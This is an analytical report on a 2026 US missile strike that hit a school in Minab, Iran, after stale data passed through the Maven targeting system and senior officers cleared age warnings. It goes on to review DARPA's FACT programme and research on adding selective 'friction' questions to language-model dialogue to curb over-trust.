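One target on the first day was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to the Los Angeles Times, two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the military had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The sequence below therefore relies on satellite images and anonymous sources.

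The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016, and a football pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg. The tool had no link to MIDB. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

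As war approached, analysts could not refresh every record. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarises a CNN report that they started with mobile and more threatening sites and left fixed ones largely unverified. This order was defensible because a missile launcher can move in an hour. But the use of a fixed building can also change, as it had in this case over seven or more years.

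In the final days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Officials involved in the inquiry said this left less time to finalise targets. The school went into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes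 them.

If the officials are right, staff believed that Maven checked the age of its sources, but no such check existed. This case doesn't fit any of the five ways friction can fail, because there was no step to remove. A one-line notice might have corrected the belief with almost no delay, although the hospital evidence suggests that many users would have stopped reading it.

Civilian-harm specialists could have provided another check. They map where civilians live and work around a target, estimate how many are likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. None reviewed the Minab site, the officials said, partly because of staff cuts and partly because of a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

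Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to people with direct knowledge who spoke to Bloomberg. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. About 200 people had once worked on the mission, and Central Command later restored a handful of positions, according to ProPublica reporting cited in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

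Such a cut reduces how many targets specialists can check. If a specialist needs 30 minutes for each target, a list of 1,000 takes 500 hours. Ten people working 12-hour days can finish in just over four days, but one person needs about six weeks. Even if commanders had invited the remaining specialist to take part, that person could have reviewed only a small share of the first day's targets. Staff cuts can therefore remove friction without anyone changing a setting or signing a waiver for a particular operation.

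Sources disagree about how much AI contributed to the mistake. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed people who had supplied stale data. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive role in choosing targets. These accounts are compatible if people created the error and then relied on the software to catch it. The case is therefore reasonable evidence about over-trust in a targeting system but much weaker evidence about over-trust in a language model.

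### Warnings that a senior officer could clear

CNN reported in July 2026 that the target-development system included deliberate friction. Messages in the system warned that some records relied on years-old data and needed another check, according to sofokleous10.gr's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of the report. A senior officer had to approve adding any site in those records to the strike list.

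This was a hard stop with second-person approval, one of the strongest designs available. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the mistake. Central Command declined to comment on the report, citing the inquiry.

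If CNN's sources are right, this is the closest public case to a friction-adding design failing in war under time pressure. "Waived", in the sense used here, fits better than CNN's word "bypassed", because people with the authority to lift the requirement did so. Junior staff could not click past the warning. The design protected against a careless analyst, but the pressure for speed came from above, and the people under the most pressure to produce targets could also clear the warnings.

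It is unclear whether commanders considered each warning or cleared many at once. A commander who read about one site and accepted the risk made a judgement, even if it was a bad one, while one who approved a whole batch may never have known that it included the Minab record. The system could have prevented batch approval by allowing approvals only one at a time, though a hurried commander might then have clicked through them by habit.

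The warnings may also have been too common to be useful. Aydogan writes that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so a warning based on age would have appeared on many of them. If 500 of 1,000 targets had a warning and an analyst needed 20 minutes to examine each site, the work would take about 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 analysts. Central Command is large enough that it could probably have managed that if recent images were available.

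But getting new images could have taken much longer. After relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies needed more than a year to update critical information on several thousand old targets there, people familiar with the work told Bloomberg. If the Iranian records were in a similar state, the realistic options in late February were to attack some sites unchecked or leave them off the first day's list.

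Commanders had a serious reason not to wait. Officials said the plan was to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and a base not struck on the first day might have launched boats or missiles the next. That reason is stronger for weapons and command centres than for a building whose current use nobody had verified.

The two accounts of warnings are hard to reconcile. If the system warned commanders about old data, it seems odd that Central Command staff were waiting for Maven to do so. The warnings may have appeared at an earlier stage, and once a senior officer had cleared them, people who later saw the target in Maven may have seen no sign of doubt. No source confirms this. If this happened, the system should have kept the warning attached to the target after approval, with the name of the officer who cleared it.

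### Would a longer review have caught the mistake?

The anonymous accounts agree that staff had less time to finalise targets and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. They do not show that a longer review would have saved the school, because no public account reports how long anyone spent on the Minab file or what a reviewer with more time would have looked at.

The mistake was probably easy to find. Military Times reports that the school was active on social media and had a website, and satellite images had shown a playground for years. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

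Yet staff had reviewed the same building several times between 2019 and the war, presumably under less pressure than in February 2026, and none of the reviews corrected the database entry. Even the officials who criticised the lack of a civilian-harm review said it was unclear whether one would have raised questions about the site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it is also unclear whether Central Command carried out the optional vetting. If it did, the one check designed to find the mistake failed to do so.

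Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, blames a shortage of trained targeting staff that predates the deadline. He said the targeting career field had withered over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He also said there was no excuse for a command that did not verify its intelligence. By his account, a longer review might still have failed with too few trained people to do it.

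New information probably mattered more than extra time. Another hour with the file would probably not have helped an officer, because the classification in it was wrong. A recent satellite image might have shown the officer the football pitch within two minutes. A compulsory 30-second delay would have done nothing by itself, but requiring an image less than a year old could have stopped the strike, or at least forced someone to admit that there was no such image.

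Central Command's handling of the aftermath has made it harder for its reviewers to learn from the mistake. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages of damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, a fuller intelligence review that is standard after a noteworthy strike. Sources also said the command had restricted the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years.

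### The re-checks added to Maven

Since the strike, Palantir has added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the features look for anything that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This person said they had already caught some anomalies but did not say how many. There is no public figure for false alarms either.

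The description suggests that the features flag problems without slowing down users whose targets have none. Public accounts do not show whether a flag blocks the strike, who has to resolve it or whether the user can override it. The Shanghai hospital's tiers suggest that these details matter a great deal, since doctors there issued nearly all the prescriptions that drew only a reminder. On a busy night, users are probably most likely to ignore flags that nobody has to resolve.

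A block would not be enough if the same commanders could clear it just as hurriedly. An officer outside the chain producing the targets would have less reason to rush. Central Command's civilian-harm team might once have filled that role, but after being cut to one person it could not have resolved hundreds of flags.

The re-check also needs different evidence from the original review. If a language model rereads the MIDB entry and finds it consistent, that is almost no evidence that the entry is correct. Some targeting experts want automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon began such a project in June. The warning "a public map shows a school here" is specific enough for an officer to investigate quickly, whereas "this record is old" is not. An enemy could exploit such a check by labelling a barracks as a school, so a flag should lead to human review of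 the site, not automatic removal of the target.

Staff could also trust the new features too much. Suppose 10 targets in 1,000 have a disqualifying error, and human reviewers find half of them, which leaves 5. If the software finds 8 and the reviewers stop checking unflagged targets, only 2 errors remain. If the software finds only 4, the same behaviour leaves 6, one more than with human review alone. Some Central Command staff reportedly believed Maven could catch stale intelligence when it had no such feature, and they may now find it even easier to assume that somebody has checked an unflagged target.

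The designers also have to decide what happens to a flag that nobody resolves in time, as the Shanghai hospital did with its timeout. The safer default for a building is to leave it off the list until someone has looked, since it will probably still be there the next day, but people could die if the same default applied to a missile launcher that is about to fire.

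## DARPA's programme for friction in dialogue with language models

The re-checks that Palantir added to Maven apparently interrupt users only when the software finds a problem. DARPA had already paid researchers to try a similar idea in conversation, through a programme called Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT). An assistant would ask a question only when it judged the question worth the delay.

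On the web page for its *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* (FACT) programme, DARPA argues that companies have a commercial reason to make language models easy to use, and that this ease can lead people to accept answers uncritically. FACT had three technical aims. If an officer asked for a convoy route, for example, the assistant would first infer from the conversation what each side was assuming, such as that a bridge was still standing. It would then estimate the consequences if the assumption was false. Finally, it would put the assumption to the officer and suggest a change of plan if necessary. One of DARPA's sample questions is "Have you explored other options?" The agency wanted the assistant to ask such questions in "high-stakes situations at decision time", when a staff is likely to have the least patience for them.

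### Eighteen months and at least three teams

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers ask industry to use dialogue* (2023) reports that DARPA planned an 18-month effort and wanted proposals by 14 December 2023. The first phase was for developing algorithms and the second for evaluating prototypes in a military application. TRDF's *U.S. DOD/DARPA*, a funding notice for staff at Israel's Technion, gives a limit of only $1 million for both phases of a project in DARPA's AI Exploration scheme, to which FACT belonged.

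At least three university teams took part:

- Colorado State and Brandeis worked on tracking what people in a conversation believe. Krishnaswamy (2024), in *DARPA FACT AIE Award*, announced the contract on 23 February 2024 and explained that language models tend to accept whatever premises they are given, even false ones.
- Northeastern, Illinois and the University of Southern California worked on expressing uncertainty. In Northeastern University's *Large language models can lie to you*, the project's leader there, Malihe Alikhani, says that a model with only 2% confidence in an answer should make that known.
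- A second group at Southern California worked with Maryland and Sydney on AI advice in Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate and deceive each other.

An 18-month contract that began in February 2024 would have ended around August 2025. No public document shows that a military user received any of the software or that the planned military evaluation took place. DARPA may have kept the results internal. Colorado State University no longer lists FACT among its active awards, and the researchers named in the university's announcement now share a project on rural healthcare. In August 2026, FACT's manager, Marge (2026), presented a different DARPA programme, AI Forge, in *Frontier AI for National Security*.

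### Moves that slow a conversation

İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025), in *Better Slow than Sorry*, define positive friction as intentional moves that slow an interaction for the sake of a better long-term result, even if the user finds them unwelcome. They describe five:

- revealing an assumption ("I assume you mean the center of town")
- pausing to reflect or change course
- restating an earlier remark for emphasis
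- giving more detail than the other person requested
- asking a question

Engineering students who labelled dialogues with these categories agreed only moderately at best (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). An army that wanted to count friction moves in its logs would need stricter definitions.

İnan and colleagues then tested three of the moves, using the language model GPT-4o mini to simulate the user. In one test the assistant booked hotels, restaurants and trains, and in the other an agent did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

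| Friction added | Booking tasks completed | Household tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Revealing assumptions | 59.0% | 52.2% |
| Asking questions | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Giving extra detail | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| All three | 62.8% | 46.1% |

All three moves together worked best for bookings. The conversations still averaged 4.8 turns, so the assistant seems to have fitted most of the friction into replies it would have given anyway. But the researchers counted turns, not seconds, and longer replies take a real user more time to read.

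The household test is more relevant to tempo because the agent had a limited number of steps, and each remark used one. Asking questions raised the success rate and cut physical actions from 19.9 to 6.1, presumably because the agent could ask where something was instead of searching for it. With all three moves, the agent did worse than one that never spoke. İnan and colleagues suspect that talking used up steps the agent needed for the task. A compulsory delay uses up review time in the same way when a headquarters expects 60 items an hour. Judging by their percentages, the limit was 50 steps, and talking took about 13 on average. That should have left enough steps for a typical run, so the extra talk may also have confused the agent.

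Both tests measured how well the assistant found out what its user wanted, not whether the user noticed the assistant's mistakes, so the results are only indirect evidence about over-trust.

### Confirming a suspected misunderstanding

The same team also built a trigger to decide when a question is needed. Dey, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Mistakes*, call it an accountability model. It works in four steps:

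1. The assistant reads the conversation and fills in a form with what the user wants. If the user asks for a park in the town centre, the form should contain both the type of attraction and the area.
2. A small classifier attached to the language model estimates, for each of 30 fields, the probability that the form should include it.
3. The software compares the form with these probabilities. It treats a completed field with a probability below 0.1 as a likely invention, and an empty field with a probability of at least 0.5 as a likely omission.
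4. The assistant either corrects the form silently or asks the user to confirm the change.

In the researchers' example, the assistant recorded "park" but missed "centre". The classifier gave the missing area a probability of 0.81, high enough to trigger a question. Dey and colleagues used a separate classifier because language models are often overconfident in what they write and give no confidence score for what they omit.

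The design was tested on 7,368 turns of booking dialogue. With Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, the whole form was correct after 64.3% of turns. Training the model together with the classifier raised this to 67.1%. Silent correction raised it further to 70.5%, and asking for confirmation raised it to 70.8%.

Asking the user was therefore better than silent correction by only about 20 turns in 7,368. A headquarters that compared accuracy and speed would choose silent correction. The argument for asking is that the user learns about the misunderstanding and may read the next answer more carefully. This experiment couldn't test that, because GPT-4o mini again played the user and the researchers assumed it would cooperate. They expect a real cooperative user to do better, since people know what they meant, but a hurried officer might agree to everything.

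The published figures give a rough estimate of how that habit would affect accuracy. A user who always agreed would accept every suggested addition and keep every entry suspected of being invented. This is equivalent to a version Dey and colleagues tested, which only added missing fields and got 69.3% of forms right. Automatic agreement would thus still be better than no check but worse than letting the software correct itself, so in this design a question is worth the user's time only if the user thinks about it.

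The probability threshold for adding a field determines how often the assistant interrupts. At 0.9, the software changed 1.5% of turns. At 0.5, it changed 7.5%, and accuracy was higher. At 0.4, it changed 8.9%, but accuracy fell slightly because more of the additions were wrong. A user would have to answer a question on slightly more than 7.5% of turns at the 0.5 threshold, because that figure leaves out suspected inventions.

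A planning staff could use this design for requests with a fixed format, such as the nine-line request for medical evacuation. Using it for a free-text course of action would be much harder, because the classifier needs a predefined list of fields and training examples. The classifier also works on the model's internal data, so an army that rents a closed commercial model would need the supplier's help. Each new model would probably need a new classifier and new thresholds, which would be difficult if updates arrived within 30 days of release, as Hegseth wants.

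### Questions for a group that disagrees

The accountability model deals with one user and one assistant, but a command post has many people who may hold conflicting beliefs. In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) train a model to intervene in such groups. They start from a "frictive state", in which one person believes something relevant to the task and another sees evidence against it. The disagreement matters if it blocks progress or puts the task at serious risk.

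For each stretch of dialogue, the training data contain a written description of the disagreement and two possible interventions, one better than the other. A good intervention prompts people to re-examine the evidence without necessarily taking a side. The training method minimises this loss:

loss = [1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′)]²

ΔR measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better intervention when given both the dialogue and the description of the disagreement. ΔR′ measures the same shift when given only the dialogue. The constant β sets how large the combined shift should be. Including both terms teaches the model to respond to the underlying disagreement as well as to the wording of the conversation.

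Nath and colleagues had few real examples to learn from. In recordings of 500 groups solving a card puzzle, people made about 3.5 probing remarks per group, or roughly one remark in ten. A second dataset had only ten groups of three, who worked out the weights of coloured blocks. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o to write and score tens of thousands of additional interventions.

GPT-4o was also the main judge. On the card puzzle, it chose the new model's interventions over a baseline model's 75.7% of the time, compared with 68.9% to 70.8% for models trained with three standard methods. On transcripts of the real block-weighing groups, the rate was 90.9% for the new model and 89.0% for the best standard method, a difference within the margin of error. A separate scoring model also rated the new method higher, but the researchers had trained that model on the same GPT-4o preferences.

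*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025), which uses the same framework to train an agent for group tasks, reports that two undergraduates checked the data by comparing 50 pairs of interventions from each dataset. They agreed almost completely on the card puzzle and moderately on the blocks. This supports the training labels but doesn't show that a real group would reason better after an intervention.

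The tests also did not require the models to decide when to intervene, which is the hardest part for a busy staff. Each model received a dialogue up to a chosen point and had to produce an intervention there. Nath and colleagues say that this timing is still an open problem and that too much friction could stop a collaboration. They suggest allowing an intervention only when the task is at risk of failure, or limiting the number of interventions. A limit would resemble the nuisance budget for fighter pilots, but nobody has measured how many interventions a staff would tolerate.

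### An earlier test with real users

Collins and colleagues tested selective friction on people in 2024, outside the DARPA programme. Their 100 participants took a short quiz, then answered multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, and could click to see a language model's answer. In the friction group of 53, people who had beaten the model's average on a topic were reminded of both scores and had to click again to see its answers on that topic.

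The model was correct about 30% of the time in foreign policy and mathematics, 60% in computer science and 90% in biology. As a result, 49 people got the extra click in mathematics, 42 in foreign policy, 12 in computer science and none in biology.

People in the friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often on all four topics, including biology, the one topic where the model was right 90% of the time and they averaged 67%. Their accuracy barely changed. Collins and colleagues suggest that the reminders either lowered people's opinion of the model in general or made them more confident in themselves. A staff that received frequent warnings about a tool's travel times might similarly stop using it to summarise reports, even if it summarised them well.

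The extra click may also have taken more time than it seems. People in the friction group spent about 4 or 5 seconds longer on each mathematics and foreign policy question, although the differences were generally not significant. Participants also learned after every question whether they and the model had been right. Staff officers seldom get such feedback, so they would have more trouble judging whether a warning about the model was fair.

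### What selective friction saves

The main attraction of a selective design is speed. If an officer spends 60 seconds on each item and only a share k of the items gets a 30-second step, then:

items an hour = 3,600 / (60 + 30k)

This gives the earlier figures of 40 items an hour for a universal step and about 57 for a step on one item in ten, compared with 60 without friction. Over a 12-hour shift, the universal step reduces output by 240 items and the selective one by about 34. If the step appeared on 56% of items, matching the share of turns with friction in İnan and colleagues' booking test with all three moves, output would fall to about 47 items an hour.

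These figures don't show whether the right items get the step. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are wrong and the step raises the share of errors reviewers catch from 50% to 70%, as in the earlier example. The next table compares a universal step with a selective one that applies to 100 items.

| Items that get the step | Wrong items among them | Extra errors caught | Time per extra error caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
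| All 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 50 minutes |
| 100, good trigger | 40 | 8 | 6 minutes |
| 100, weak trigger | 15 | 3 | 17 minutes |
| 100, chosen at random | 5 | 1 | 50 minutes |

Selective friction keeps most of the benefit and takes a tenth of the time if it has a good trigger. It would also be right 40% of the time, which is better than many hospital alerts. With a weak trigger, the headquarters is still fast but loses most of the protection.

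As with Maven's re-checks, users may check less carefully when the software raises no question. If they catch 40% instead of 50% of the 35 wrong items that the weak trigger misses, they miss three or four more errors, which cancels the benefit of the step. With the good trigger, the same drop would make them miss only one more error.

### Confident errors and shared mistakes

A trigger based on uncertainty can't catch an error made with high confidence. In Dey and colleagues' test, the form was wrong after 29% of turns even with user confirmation, which had removed only about one in nine of the remaining errors. The classifier also estimates only whether a field belongs in the form. If an assistant records the wrong grid reference in the right field, nothing in the design triggers a question about it.

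In the Minab case the error was in the source, so a language model could have summarised the old record accurately and with little uncertainty. A trigger based on the record's age would have prompted a question, as the warnings CNN reported apparently did, but one based on the model's confidence probably would not have.

Nath and colleagues' method has a similar weakness because it starts from disagreement. An assistant that looked for conflicting beliefs would have found none when two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile. An enemy could exploit this by planting several reports that support the same false conclusion.

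A headquarters could add other triggers, such as old data, a single source or serious consequences if the answer is wrong. DARPA's second aim, assessing the consequences of an action, suggests triggers of this kind. But each trigger adds interruptions, and a rule that covered every strike would return a targeting desk to 40 items an hour.

### What a military trial would have to record

None of the published tests studied soldiers, imposed a real deadline on people or measured the same users over several weeks. ALFWorld's step limit resembles a deadline, but it applied to software. In its BECAREFUL project, the Northeastern, Illinois and Southern California team names unreliable communications as a cause of misunderstandings. But neither İnan's nor Dey's experiments simulated a poor connection, which would make every extra question take longer.

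The Diplomacy work came closest to a wargame. According to the University of Maryland, researchers gave AI advice to novice and experienced players in a dozen games, and some of it helped novices compete with experienced players. In another experiment listed on the Maryland project page, people checked factual claims faster with a language model's explanations than with a search, and with similar accuracy overall, but they over-trusted the explanations when the model was wrong. Showing them arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-trust, but worked no better than showing them the retrieved evidence. Giving staff a link to the original report might therefore work as well as asking them a well-designed question.

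The trial suggested earlier for the Army, with errors planted in AI drafts, could show whether selective friction works in a command post. Besides counting the errors that reach the final order and watching for the use of other tools, testers would have to record for each item:

- whether the software asked a question about it
- how long the officer took to respond, and whether the answer changed the decision
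- whether the officer checked a source or simply agreed

The trial would also have to count errors among the items that drew no question, because those errors would not appear in a log of the questions.

Testers would need about 93 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 50% to 70%. If one item in 20 is wrong, each group would have to review 1,860 items, which takes 31 hours at 60 items an hour. If one in 100 is wrong, each group would need 155 hours. These are minimums, since errors reviewed by the same officer are not fully independent. Testers could save time by planting more errors, but officers who kept finding mistakes would probably become more careful than usual.

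Testers would have to repeat the measurement after several weeks to see whether officers had started agreeing by habit. They should also let the staff change the threshold and record who changed it and when. Otherwise, the trial can't show whether a staff would raise it on a busy night to stop the questions.
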